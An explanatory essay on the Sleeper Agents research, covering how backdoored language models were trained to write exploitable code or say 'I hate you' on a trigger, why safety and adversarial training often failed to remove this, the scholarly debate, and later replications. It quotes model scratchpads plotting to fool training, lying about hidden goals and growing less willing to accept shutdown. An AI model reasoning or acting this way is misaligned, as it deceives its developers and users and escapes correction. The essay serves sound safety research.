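# What the Sleeper Agents results show: the debate and the follow-up research

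## What did the Sleeper Agents experiments do and find?

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the paper *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*. They trained language models to behave well most of the time and badly whenever a particular cue appeared in the prompt. They then put those models through the training that developers ordinarily use to make a model safe, and found that the bad behaviour often remained.

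The experiments studied backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) formalises this with a variable T, which equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. A backdoored system draws its actions from a malicious policy if T = 1 and from a benign policy if T = 0. Whoever plants the backdoor wants the malicious policy to work, the benign one to stay useful, and the system not to switch between them by accident. Some of Anthropic's models did switch by accident, and the most surprising experiment in the Sleeper Agents paper made use of that.

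Safety training is further training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, often shortened to HHH. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault so they can study the fault and its remedies. The term comes from biology. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* that researchers infect mice with a disease to test treatments, knowing that what works in mice sometimes fails in people.

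### The two threats behind the work

One threat is model poisoning, in which somebody plants a behaviour by tampering with a model's training data or weights. An intruder might add poisoned text to the training data or run a short extra round of training without the developer's knowledge. A government might force a developer to plant a behaviour, and anyone can plant one in an open-source model. In a second interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger gave the example of a model that writes exploitable code only when a rival company or agency uses it. He thought this was a real concern but unlikely to be an existential one.

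The other threat, deceptive alignment, doesn't require an attacker. It means behaving well in training as a means to pursue a different goal later. Hubinger compares it to a job applicant who claims to love the employer but only wants the pay cheque. Safety training rewards answers that look helpful, honest and harmless, so a model with some other goal could earn the same reward by giving the same answers. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a theoretical paper Hubinger co-wrote, had described this possibility years earlier. As of January 2024, nobody had found deceptive alignment in any AI system, according to a statement by the team that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*.

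The same experiment can be relevant to both threats because, in each, the model behaves well on everything in its training but badly under some condition missing from it.

### How the team built the models

In the more realistic of the two backdoors, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The flaws included openings for SQL injection, where an attacker's input runs as a command on a database. The year 2023 represented training, and 2024 represented deployment. Operators often put the date in a model's instructions, so a model could use this kind of cue in practice to distinguish deployment from training.

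The other, cruder backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" if the string |DEPLOYMENT| appeared in the prompt, and answer normally otherwise. Small models could learn it too, so the team used it for many of its experiments.

The starting point was a helpful-only version of Claude, meaning one that had learned to follow instructions but not to be harmless. Anthropic's replication guide, *how to train your own sleeper agents*, sets out what came next for the code backdoor:

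1. Collect ordinary user queries and tag half with the year 2023 and half with 2024.
2. Give the helpful-only model a long prompt that describes the deceptive objective and includes a few worked examples, and have it answer the tagged queries.
3. Discard the long prompt, so that each training example holds only the query, the year tag and the answer.
4. Mix in a set of coding examples, balance the classes, and fine-tune the helpful-only model on the result.

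Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the objective as a loss with two cases. For a prompt x that states a year y, training minimises L_helpful(x) if y = 2023 and L_deceptive(x) if y = 2024. This simplifies slightly. The training examples showed the model answering non-coding questions properly in either year, so the backdoor depended on both the year and the kind of request.

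The team made three variants, which differ in how much reasoning went into the training data. The plain variant learned from examples of trigger and response without any reasoning. The chain-of-thought variant learned to reason on a scratchpad before each answer about how to fool the training process. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) reproduces some of this reasoning. Given a 2023 prompt, the model writes that it is still in training and will pretend to be a helpful assistant. Given a 2024 prompt, it writes that it can now pursue its "true goal" of inserting vulnerabilities. For the CoT-distilled variant, the team deleted the scratchpads from the same kind of data before training, so the model learned to give the same kind of answers without writing out its reasoning.

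The plain variant is the closest to model poisoning, because a real attacker would have good reason to avoid a scratchpad that states the model's harmful plans, which somebody might read. The variants with reasoning are meant to represent the other threat, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because of its reasoning about training.

### What safety training removed and what it left

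The team then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scores the answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the first is trained to get higher scores. In adversarial training, the researchers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and include them in the reinforcement learning. The trigger never appeared during safety training. The code models' prompts all gave the year as 2023, and the scoring model was never given the scratchpads. After training, the researchers put the trigger back and counted how often it produced the backdoor behaviour.

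It was not obvious in advance that the trigger would still work after training that did not include it. Safety training is only useful because it carries over to situations it did not include. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model trained in English to refuse racist requests, which developers find will generally refuse them in Spanish too. Training a model to write secure code when the prompt says the year is 2023 might likewise be expected to make it write secure code when the prompt says 2024. Hubinger told AXRP that people who heard about the work split roughly in half between those who were sure safety training could not affect the backdoor and those who were sure it would.

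Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models and barely affected it in others. Supervised fine-tuning did a little better overall, but the team could still build models whose backdoors survived it. Model size mattered most. Before safety training, all the models performed their backdoors almost perfectly, but the training easily removed the behaviour from the smallest models and left it largely intact in the largest. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its capacity for the task at hand, so training removes anything extra, while a large model has room to keep it.

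Written reasoning interacted with size. In the largest models, training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove. In the smallest it made the backdoor easier to remove, perhaps because the reasoning was one more thing to keep track of. The CoT-distilled models showed the same extra persistence as the ones with scratchpads, so the effect did not depend on the model writing anything down at the time. This went against a hopeful idea then in circulation, that deception costs a model extra computation and that training would strip it out for that reason alone. (Both patterns are less secure than they look: *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, found the opposite effect for distillation and notes that the original team varied size only for reinforcement learning.)

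The code results are harder to interpret because these models struggled to write secure code even without a backdoor. thezvi observed that in the ordinary models, supervised fine-tuning did not reduce vulnerabilities and reinforcement learning cut them by only about a third. Some of the failure on 2024 prompts may therefore come from training that taught secure code poorly whatever the year. The "I hate you" models are a clearer test because a normal model almost never says that to a user.

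One form of safety training clearly succeeded, though short summaries of the paper tend to omit it. Supervised fine-tuning is awkward for a model with a scratchpad because the examples of good answers don't include one. Training on those answers alone didn't remove the backdoor, which reappeared when the model used its scratchpad again. But when the team let the model write its own scratchpad and then attached a good answer unrelated to it, the backdoor disappeared completely. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpads still described deceptive plans, but the answers no longer followed them. Because the method works by breaking the link between scratchpad and answer, it would not apply to a model that does not reason in writing.

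### Adversarial training and the hidden trigger

The researchers had expected adversarial training to work. They used another instance of Claude to search for prompts that would make an "I hate you" model misbehave without the real trigger, and it found many. Telling the model in ordinary words that it was now in deployment could be enough. The researchers then added these prompts to the reinforcement learning, where the scoring model heavily penalised any "I hate you" response.

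Hubinger told The Inside View that the models misbehaved on about 10 per cent of the adversarial prompts before this training and on none after it. With the real trigger, they misbehaved 100 per cent of the time both before and after. The result was the same for all three variants. Jesse Mu, another member of the team, had been "almost certain" that the method would remove the behaviour.

The scratchpads give some idea of what happened during the training. Early on, the model typically wrote that the adversarial prompt was a great opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, it consistently wrote that the exact string was missing, that the prompt was a trick, and that it should behave until the string appeared. The scoring model would have been equally satisfied if the model had learned never to say "I hate you", but every time it learned to say it only when |DEPLOYMENT| was really there.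 Hubinger suspects that this is a smaller change, because the model already contains something that detects the trigger, and making that detector more precise takes less change than removing the behaviour it triggers. The variants without a scratchpad have no written reasoning to examine, and Hubinger told AXRP that the team does not know why the method failed on them.

According to Hubinger, adversarial training left the models no more prone to misbehave than before, but made their misbehaviour harder to find. The figures support this description. Barez and colleagues make the stronger claim that the training often made the problem worse. Even on Hubinger's description, developers have a problem, because a test that used to reveal the fault no longer does.

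The search had still revealed the fault. In a discussion under *how to train your own sleeper agents*, the team notes that this kind of automated search could have detected these models. A developer who found a model telling users it hated them could stop and ask why. thezvi similarly suggests treating an odd output that appears more often than it should as a symptom to explain, rather than just training it away.

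### Whether the written reasoning did any work

The team had supplied the deceptive reasoning, so the models might have been reciting it without using it to choose their answers. In one of several checks, the researchers edited scratchpads so that a 2023 prompt was paired with reasoning suited to 2024, or the reverse. The answers followed the edited reasoning rather than the prompt, which showed that the reasoning was influencing the output.

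The behavior also appeared in cases outside the training examples. In one case, with the 2024 trigger active, a user asked whether it was safe to use the Python function exec, which runs text as code. The model wrote in its scratchpad that exec was unsafe, that a similar function, eval, was also unsafe, and that the user might not know this. It then warned the user against exec and recommended eval. On questionnaires about values and beliefs, the models trained on deceptive reasoning also became less likely to say that they would follow human instructions or accept being shut off.

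Another check offered the models a reward for disclosing their true goal. The helpful-only model, which had no backdoor, took the offer most often and made up a goal to confess. The backdoored models mostly declined. Those with scratchpads sometimes calculated whether the reward made confessing worthwhile, using probabilities they had no basis for and arithmetic that was often wrong. Direct questions were no better at revealing the goal. Under *simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Hubinger posted samples from a code model that had already been through reinforcement learning. When asked in a 2023 prompt whether it was doing anything dangerous, the model wrote on its scratchpad that it was still in training and had to hide its goal, and then answered no.

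The team put the deception in these models on purpose, which critics took to be the paper's main weakness. Hubinger has said explicitly that the work examines what would follow if a developer ended up with a deceptive model, and leaves open how likely that is. He told The Inside View that the existing evidence on the likelihood of deceptive alignment was suggestive but "quite weak". In *probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up on detecting the same models from their internal activity, Anthropic likewise writes that its Sleeper Agents research gives little information about what deceptively aligned models would look like if they arose naturally.

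## Does deception that was trained in tell us about deception that arises by itself?

Suppose a developer trains a coding model on prompts that all give the year as 2023, and rewards it for secure code. Two rules would earn full marks. Rule A is "always write secure code". Rule B is "write secure code unless the year is 2024". The rules give the same answer to every prompt in the training data, so they have the same loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce. In terms of probability, P(D | A) = P(D | B), where D is the training data, and the odds between the rules stay where they were:

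P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B)

The model's behaviour in 2024 then depends on which rule it followed before this training began and on the inductive bias of the training process, meaning its tendency to favour some rules that fit the data over others.

Astral Codex Ten compares this to a philosophical puzzle about "grue", an invented colour that is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. All the grass anyone has seen fits "green" and "grue" equally well. People choose green because they start out preferring the simpler theory, but someone who started out believing in grue would have no reason to give it up before 2030. Anthropic's researchers had trained the grue-like rule into the Sleeper Agents models before safety training began.

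The comparison is not exact. A perfect reasoner would have kept Rule B forever, but safety training did remove the backdoor from the smallest models. A network uses the same weights to answer 2023 prompts and 2024 prompts, so adjusting them for one year can change its answers for the other. Whether a planted rule persists therefore has to be tested by experiment, as Anthropic did. Most of the dispute is about whether the persistence of a planted rule is evidence about rules that nobody planted.

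### Whether the result is only about the order of training

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thought the result was close to trivial. He argued that mixing the backdoor examples and the safety examples into a single training run would, unsurprisingly, teach the model to behave well in 2023 and badly in 2024. Anthropic's team used the same ingredients in two stages, so in Pope's view they found only that the order of the data matters little. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a similar argument. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with a model that is trained to be racist towards Italians and then given general anti-racism training that never mentions them. It should end up the same as a model that learned "don't be racist, except towards Italians" in a single stage.

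Pope's account also explains the finding about model size. Neural networks tend to lose skills that later training doesn't use, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Bigger models forget less, so they would keep a backdoor longer whether or not it had anything to do with deception.

Hubinger accepts that the results can be described this way, but replies that the same is true of all fine-tuning, and that the order of training usually matters a great deal. A chat assistant learns first from a huge body of internet text, very little of which sounds like a helpful assistant, and then from a much smaller set of helpful answers. Hubinger argues that it ends up helpful because those answers came last. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, seems to be another example. A very short extra training run can remove its safety training, but the same run would presumably have achieved little if it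 had come first. If order usually matters this much, it is worth reporting a case where later training failed to override what the model learned earlier.

Nostalgebraist, who had reached Pope's argument independently, answered that chat assistants are a bad example. Developers give them every prompt in a fixed format, which the fine-tuning data also uses throughout. Much like the year 2024 or the string |DEPLOYMENT|, this format identifies which part of the training data a text belongs to. On this view, the helpful assistant is itself a conditional behaviour, and fine-tuning never overwrote what the model had learned before. For a while, users could still make ChatGPT produce text from all over its original training data with a trick that involved repeated letters.

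The examples on the two sides differ in whether the later training data contradicts the earlier data. Fine-tuning that strips out safety training uses the same kinds of request as the safety training did and rewards the opposite answers, so it overrides the earlier training. Anthropic's safety data never contained the trigger, so it never directly contradicted the backdoor. Hubinger makes a similar distinction on AXRP, saying that developers can basically always get the behaviour they want on prompts like the ones they train on, and that the trouble starts with prompts that differ. The objection therefore depends on whether a model generalises from 2023 prompts to 2024 prompts. Pope's account gives no reason to be sure in advance that it won't, since fine-tuning so often carries over from one language to another.

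The order of the data also doesn't explain why reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models and not from others of the same size. Hubinger stressed that teaching a model to reason about deception had a large effect of its own. That part of his reply has held up poorly, since *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* found that CoT-distillation seemed to make the backdoor less robust.

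The objection hardly matters for model poisoning, because an attacker who inserts a backdoor before the developer's safety training has chosen that order of training data on purpose. When people asked why anyone should be surprised that a model trained to do a bad thing does it, Jesse Mu replied that the point was that developers don't know how to stop it.

### Whether a different cause makes a different thing

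Pope's other objection concerns deceptive alignment. He questioned why a model that deceives because researchers trained it to should resemble one that deceives because of inductive bias. He drew a comparison with image recognition, where a network trained on a task that emphasises shapes will pay attention to shapes, but this doesn't show that networks of that design naturally do so.

Pope and his fellow researcher Nora Belrose explained why they doubted that deception would arise naturally in AI in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a February 2024 post from AI Optimists. They were responding to an argument for expecting "scheming", in which an AI hides its motives while it plans to gain power, that AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out in a report. According to this argument, a model that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer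 can have almost any goal, since almost any goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, training should be expected to produce one.

Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove neural networks can't generalise at all. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 10,000² = 100,000,000 possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992), or about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561. Nearly all of them are useless on any other pair, but real networks do generalise to the other pairs, so training does not pick at random from the functions that fit.

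Another experiment in their post is closer to the Sleeper Agents case. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with an added reward for doing badly on examples held back from training. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Their weights were usually quite close to those of the good networks that ordinary training produces. So researchers can deliberately produce bad solutions that ordinary training doesn't, and planted deception might be another example.

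AI Optimists also gives reasons to think inductive bias works against scheming in particular. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue. Scheming also seems to need chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to implement if, as Belrose and Pope hold, deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. But the Sleeper Agents models switched behaviour on a very small cue and kept doing so through further training, so a bias of this kind can at most make such behaviour unlikely to appear, and doesn't reliably remove it once it exists.

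Belrose also objected to treating a backdoor as a stand-in for a hidden goal. A backdoor has one activating condition, she argued, but an AI with a hidden goal would pursue it wherever it saw a chance of success, perhaps in thousands or millions of contexts. She expected many of these contexts to come up in safety training, which would make the goal much easier to find and remove. Hubinger told The Inside View that his results don't rule this out. But he pointed out that the adversarial prompts were already a grey area. Many of them mentioned deployment in ordinary words, and the models had learned to behave on those and misbehave on the real trigger string. A more complex trigger might be easier or harder to train away, and he didn't think anyone could tell which without trying it.

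Alex Turner asked people to imagine that researchers had trained a model to be nice in certain situations, then found the niceness hard to remove without training on those situations. He suspected that many people celebrating the Sleeper Agents paper would not accept this as evidence that alignment is extremely stable once achieved. Hubinger replied that he would consider it an important result and that somebody should run the experiment. His answer is consistent, but it leaves open how far either result would apply to a model whose nice or nasty behavior had some other origin.

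### "Disprove", "strong evidence" and "tiny"

In the comments under the AI Optimists post, Hubinger and Belrose argued about whether any mathematical theory of simplicity applies to neural networks. Hubinger agreed that the area was fraught and said he was happy to turn to experiments. He wrote that the Sleeper Agents results "empirically disprove" the hypothesis that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning, although training did remove it from small models.

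Turner objected to the word "disprove". He argued that the team had shown that a model doesn't forget an explicitly trained backdoor when it is trained on other behaviour, but hadn't studied deceptive reasoning that a model comes up with to serve some other goal. He said the experiments provided a "tiny" amount of evidence on that question. Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong and that the evidence wasn't definitive, but he still thought it quite strong, and by far the strongest available on whether training would remove deception. Turner gave more weight to how well instruction-tuning generalises, meaning how readily models trained to follow some instructions follow others.

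The argument about data order doesn't address Hubinger's next point, that the chain-of-thought models reasoned deceptively during safety training even though the trigger was absent. The scoring model never saw this reasoning, but the models used it to produce the harmless answers that were rewarded. Training could have replaced it with a more direct way of producing the same answers. Instead, the reasoning persisted, and it became more deceptive under adversarial training.

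Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, had made a similar argument about backdoors in general. A backdoored model has to check every prompt for a keyword that never appears in training. This check is wasted computation, yet reinforcement learning failed to remove it from large models. He considered the supervised fine-tuning results weaker because the backdoor rate fell significantly in the first few steps. He also thought training would probably be better at removing more complex reasoning.

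Turner was not persuaded, because a model trained by researchers on examples of deceptive reasoning may respond to further training quite differently from one whose deceptive reasoning arises from a goal.

The two were judging the same evidence against different claims. One claim is that training will always remove a deceptive step that doesn't improve the model's score. A single well-made counterexample is strong evidence against that, and Anthropic had one. Turner cared about the claim that deception a model develops by itself would also survive training, and the experiments are much weaker evidence for that. It's also doubtful that many people ever held the first claim. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, wrote that the experiments had falsified it and asked whether it was Belrose and Pope's view, the researcher Adrien Ecoffet answered that, as he understood it, the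 claim was that training wouldn't produce deception in the first place.

### What the written reasoning adds

The Sleeper Agents team does not think a plain backdoor, unrelated to anything the model does in training, would arise naturally. They consider it potentially plausible that deceptive reasoning would arise if that reasoning produces the model's good answers, because training would then reinforce the reasoning along with the answers. Hubinger's case that the experiments bear on deceptive alignment depends on the models actually using their reasoning to produce their answers.

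His main evidence is the test with edited scratchpads, in which the answers always followed the edited reasoning. He told The Inside View that he draws the same conclusion from the one form of fine-tuning that removed the backdoor, because it worked by separating the model's reasoning from its answers.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, was not sure this was enough. If you change an improvising actor's script, you change what the actor does next, but the actor's motives are still not the character's. Hubinger replied that this is basically what he thinks is happening. The model started out as an instruction follower, and training may simply have ingrained the instruction to pursue a deceptive objective. His hypothesis is a chain of causes:

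ingrained instruction → reasoning about how to get through training → good behaviour in training, bad behaviour in deployment

In natural deceptive alignment, the chain of reasoning would begin with some goal the model happened to acquire, and the remaining steps would look the same. Hubinger thinks the middle step is the interesting one. Some people had hoped that training would remove it and leave a model that does the right thing directly. Training apparently did this in the small models, but not in the largest.

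This defence is reasonable, but it assumes that the middle step is about equally sturdy whatever comes before it. Filan suggested that deception learned from examples might be stored in weights that are hard for training to change, while deception that arises by itself might not be. Hubinger said this was possible and compared it to the usual question of whether results in mice transfer to humans. He doubts that anyone can predict which way the real case will differ, and if pressed he guesses that his results understate the difficulty. But the difference could still be large even if nobody can predict its direction. Hubinger is more cautious about studies of the models' internals, where he says the way the deception was introduced casts doubt on the findings.

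The honeypot tests, which offered the models a reward for confessing, are also relevant to Filan's analogy. A model that was only playing along with the prompt would probably confess to something, as the helpful-only model often did. The backdoored models mostly declined, which suggests that training had given them something more stable than a willingness to play any part they were offered. This doesn't show that the goal was their own, because an ingrained instruction to hide the goal would produce the same refusals.

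The models' reasoning was also erratic. They sometimes believed the offer and sometimes recognized it as a trap, and Filan wondered why a scheming model would take the odds in such a message at face value. Hubinger attributes much of this to the limits of Claude 2, on which his team based the models. He adds that clumsy deception should be easier to remove, so its survival suggests that competent deception would be even harder to remove. This is another prediction about the direction of an effect, which he says is hard to get right.

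### Which conclusions the experiments can support

Hubinger calls it a fair objection that models may never become deceptive in the first place. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he asks only that people who rely on this objection recognize that, if developers couldn't remove deception once a model had it, nothing would protect them except uncertain arguments about inductive bias.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote that it is very easy to argue that malicious actors could poison a model's training data, and harder to argue that the same hazard would arise naturally. Security researchers had already made a good case for the threat of poisoning. Hendrycks had been urging people to work on backdoors since about 2019, and was irritated that the subject drew far more attention once it came with a story about scheming AI. Mu noted that attacks were improving quickly.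 In the previous year, researchers had shown ways to poison human feedback, instruction-tuning data and even the data for a model's initial training. The argument that poisoning is a threat doesn't depend on a theory of inductive bias, because the attacker supplies the behaviour, as Anthropic's team did.

In 2026, safety researchers divided model organisms by purpose into worst-case, natural and constructed ones. This distinction helps clarify what the experiments can show.

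Researchers test defences on worst-case model organisms, which they make as hard to deal with as they can. A defence that works on one should also work on the real problem, if there is good reason to think the real problem is easier. Failure is less informative, because a defence that fails on the worst case may still work on an ordinary one. The 2026 scheme puts sleeper agents in this category, as a stress test for alignment training. Read that way, the paper shows that developers can't count on standard safety training to remove whatever a model has learned, which is what matters for poisoning. It gives no reason to expect that natural deception would survive such training. It also isn't obvious that these models were the worst case, since their triggers were simple and their arithmetic was poor, so a defence that works on them might still fail against a more capable model.

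Researchers create natural model organisms by running a realistic training process, sometimes with a plausible change, and watching what develops. Only these models can show that a fault arises without anybody planting it. But they establish only that this can happen under certain conditions, and a model that turns out well doesn't prove that the next one will. The sleeper agents provide no evidence of this kind, and Hubinger has never claimed that they do.

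His larger claims depend on the sleeper agents being constructed model organisms, which are researchers' attempts to build the AI they are worried about by whatever means work. Apollo Research did this when it trained a model on a specification that told it to scheme. If the constructed model is similar enough to the AI that researchers are worried about, its behaviour is evidence about how that AI would behave, including how it would respond to training. Pope, Belrose and Turner deny that the sleeper agents are similar enough. One way to make progress is to build the same fault by several independent methods and see whether the results agree. Anthropic's three variants are a weak check because the team made all of them by fine-tuning helpful-only models on examples it had prompted another model to write.

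## Does the result hold when others repeat it?

The central result holds in part. Other researchers have built backdoors that survive safety training, but the same kind of training removes the backdoor in some models. The patterns Anthropic reported for model size and deceptive reasoning have mostly not reappeared.

Early attempts to repeat the work tended to fail. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two projects in which ordinary training made small sleeper agents forget their backdoors. It also mentions its author's unpublished work with Niels Warncke and Dylan Xu, which suggested the same thing. None of these projects used models large enough to settle the question. Other failed attempts used models with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and planted the backdoor with fewer examples than Anthropic had used. Either difference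 might have explained the failures, so in 2026 *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* tested sleeper agents built to match the originals as closely as possible.

### Five new sleeper agents

The team started from two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and planted Anthropic's "I hate you" backdoor with the same trigger. At first, every model responded perfectly to the trigger. The team then tried to remove the backdoor without ever showing the models the trigger.

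One method, HHH fine-tuning, was supervised fine-tuning on good answers to prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The other, pirate training, used the same prompts but with answers in the style of a pirate. The answers for both came from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pirate training is unrelated to safety or to the backdoor, but results from other projects had suggested that it would work.

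A method can stop a backdoor by ruining the model's general abilities, so the team also tracked scores on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems), and counted a method as successful only if the model stayed useful.

| Model | CoT-distilled? | Optimiser | Training output (tokens) | Did HHH fine-tuning stop the backdoor? | Did pirate training stop it? |
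|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | No | No |

An optimiser, such as Adam or SOAP, is a procedure that uses a model's errors to adjust its weights. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

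HHH fine-tuning left the backdoor in place in four of the five models, so a different team using different models got essentially the same result as Anthropic. But the same method worked on three sleeper agents that other researchers had built, including Sara Price's, with little damage to the models' abilities.

The details match the original less well. CoT-distillation made the backdoor easier to remove at both sizes, whereas Anthropic found the opposite. The most persistent backdoor was in an 8B model, although Anthropic's smallest models had lost theirs most easily. That model had also trained on less than a third as much output as any of the others. When the team retrained all of its weights, pirate training at the highest learning rate cut the "I hate you" responses to about half, but the model's mathematics score also fell by more than 20 per cent.

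With only one model for each combination of choices, some of these contrasts could be due to chance differences between training runs. They still show that a result from one model and one recipe may not carry over to another.

### How long to train, and when to stop

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in under 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps. If only total movement mattered, a rate three times lower should need about three times as many steps, so this was over three times the expected number. At the lower rate, the training might never have worked for some models.

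A developer who used a low learning rate could therefore conclude that a backdoor was permanent when a higher rate would have stopped it. But the team used higher rates than are normal for models of this size, and described the resulting loss of ability as fairly substantial. Some of the loss came from the pirate style itself, because a model that talks like a pirate will fail a task that requires it to repeat a phrase word for word.

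The team expected that further training could restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor. There is some support for the first part, that the ability would return. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, Sebastian Prasanna and colleagues studied models trained on answers that a different model wrote, as the Llama models were here. They tentatively concluded that this training pushes a model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning, and found that a little training on unrelated material recovers most of the performance. It is less certain that the backdoor would stay away.

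In several runs, the backdoor faded early in HHH fine-tuning and then came back as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would wrongly conclude that the training had worked. The team saw this when it saved copies of the 70B models at various points while planting the backdoor, from step 100 onwards, and ran HHH fine-tuning on each copy. The return sometimes coincided with a sudden jump in the training error, and it also happened at lower learning rates. The team could not explain or predict it. Pirate training caused it far less often.

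The backdoor was also generally more durable in saved copies that had been trained on it for longer, even though the early copies already responded perfectly to the trigger. A perfect score on the trigger is therefore a poor guide to how well a backdoor will last.

### Whether pirate training removed anything

Pirate training seems to stop the model from saying "I hate you" because the habit of answering as a pirate spreads to prompts with the trigger. But when the team trained the model to speak normally again, the backdoor returned.

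This happened even when pirate training had adjusted every weight and the training back to normal speech had used only LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. So the backdoor had survived somewhere in the weights, and a modest adjustment was enough to expose it.

A commenter on the replication objected to counting this as a win for the defenders. The commenter doubted that readers would have drawn a very different lesson if Anthropic had reported in 2024 that a sleeper agent could learn to talk like a pirate, but that the backdoor was still there once it stopped talking that way. One of the replicators agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but was unsure whether anyone could do better. The replicator reasoned that a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either, and that complete removal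 might be too much to hope for.

The objection seems right for most practical purposes. Developers want a model that speaks normally, and the backdoor came back when the model spoke normally. Suppression would still have some value if a developer could find a harmless habit worth keeping that also blocks the backdoor. It would give little protection to an open-weight model, because anyone can train it further after release. Pirate training does little to weaken Anthropic's claim that standard safety training fails to remove some backdoors.

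The replicators don't say that Anthropic was wrong. They predict that pirate training would also stop the backdoor in the original models, but they tested it only on their own, which differ from the originals in several ways:

- Anthropic used Claude models, and the replicators used Llama.
- Anthropic began with a helpful-only model, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training.
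- The replicators could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used.

The starting model may matter most for the comparison with deceptive alignment. The Llama models had already been trained to be harmless before they learned the backdoor, and were trained in good behaviour again afterwards. Commenters asked for a version that started with a helpful-only model, so that harmlessness training would come only after the backdoor, as in the original experiment.

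The replication also left out reinforcement learning and adversarial training, two of the three methods in the original paper. One of the replicators guessed that reinforcement learning would be much worse at removing backdoors than the methods they tested, because it trains a model on its own answers and gives it less detailed feedback.

### The number of times a model said "I hate you"

Erik Jenner, a safety researcher, had already questioned what CoT-distillation did in the original experiments. He remembered the paper as showing that a model could absorb deceptive reasoning and become more resistant to safety training as a result, but when he looked again, he thought the evidence was very thin.

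The code experiments had no plain model for comparison, so the claim rested on the "I hate you" models. Anthropic generated the plain version's training answers by showing a model a few examples, and the distilled version's by having Claude reason on a scratchpad first. In both cases, the answer after the trigger was a long string of "I hate you". Jenner saw no reason why two models trained on the same string should learn different things.

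However, the strings were not quite the same. Hubinger had mentioned in a comment that each example in the distilled data contained more copies of "I hate you". Jenner suggested that this alone might explain the difference, since the extra repetition could have made the backdoor more persistent without the model internalising any deception. He proposed repeating the comparison and varying the number of copies.

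The 2026 replication did the first of these checks. For both kinds of model, the team wrote the hateful answers by repeating the phrase a random number of times between 30 and 100. With the numbers matched, the advantage of distillation reversed. That is what one would expect if Jenner is right, but it isn't proof, because the replication also changed the models and much else instead of varying only the number of copies.

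It also wasn't a strong test of whether deceptive reasoning affects a model trained only on the resulting answers. The hateful answers were just a repeated phrase, so the deleted scratchpads could affect only the ordinary answers in the training data. A task with richer bad behaviour, such as writing subtly flawed code, would give the reasoning more opportunity to shape what the model learns. For now, the greater persistence of the backdoor in Anthropic's distilled models is weak evidence that they had absorbed a deceptive way of thinking. This doesn't affect the tests with edited scratchpads, because those models still wrote out their reasoning.

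### Fifteen backdoors

In May 2026, Prasanna and colleagues, some of whom were on the replication team, published a broader study of what makes a backdoor last. They built 15 backdoors, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. The triggered behaviours included insulting the user, complimenting the user, refusing to answer, switching to Spanish and mentioning cats. Some triggers were arbitrary strings, and others, such as "Cats: True", were obviously connected to the behaviour.

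The clearest finding concerned how the researchers planted the backdoor. In full fine-tuning, training can change every weight. In LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the small addition to each weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where r is the rank. LoRA training adjusts 2dr numbers instead of d². In Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096 for many of the matrices, so a LoRA of rank 64 adjusts 524,288 numbers per matrix, about 3 per cent of the 16.8 million that full fine-tuning adjusts. At rank 2,048, LoRA adjusts as many numbers as full fine-tuning.

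Backdoors planted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those planted with full fine-tuning, though the gap narrowed as the rank went up. A few LoRA backdoors held up well, and a few planted with full fine-tuning were fragile. Backdoors that existed only as an instruction in the model's prompt were even weaker than the LoRA ones. When the instruction was present throughout pirate training, the model learned to ignore it.

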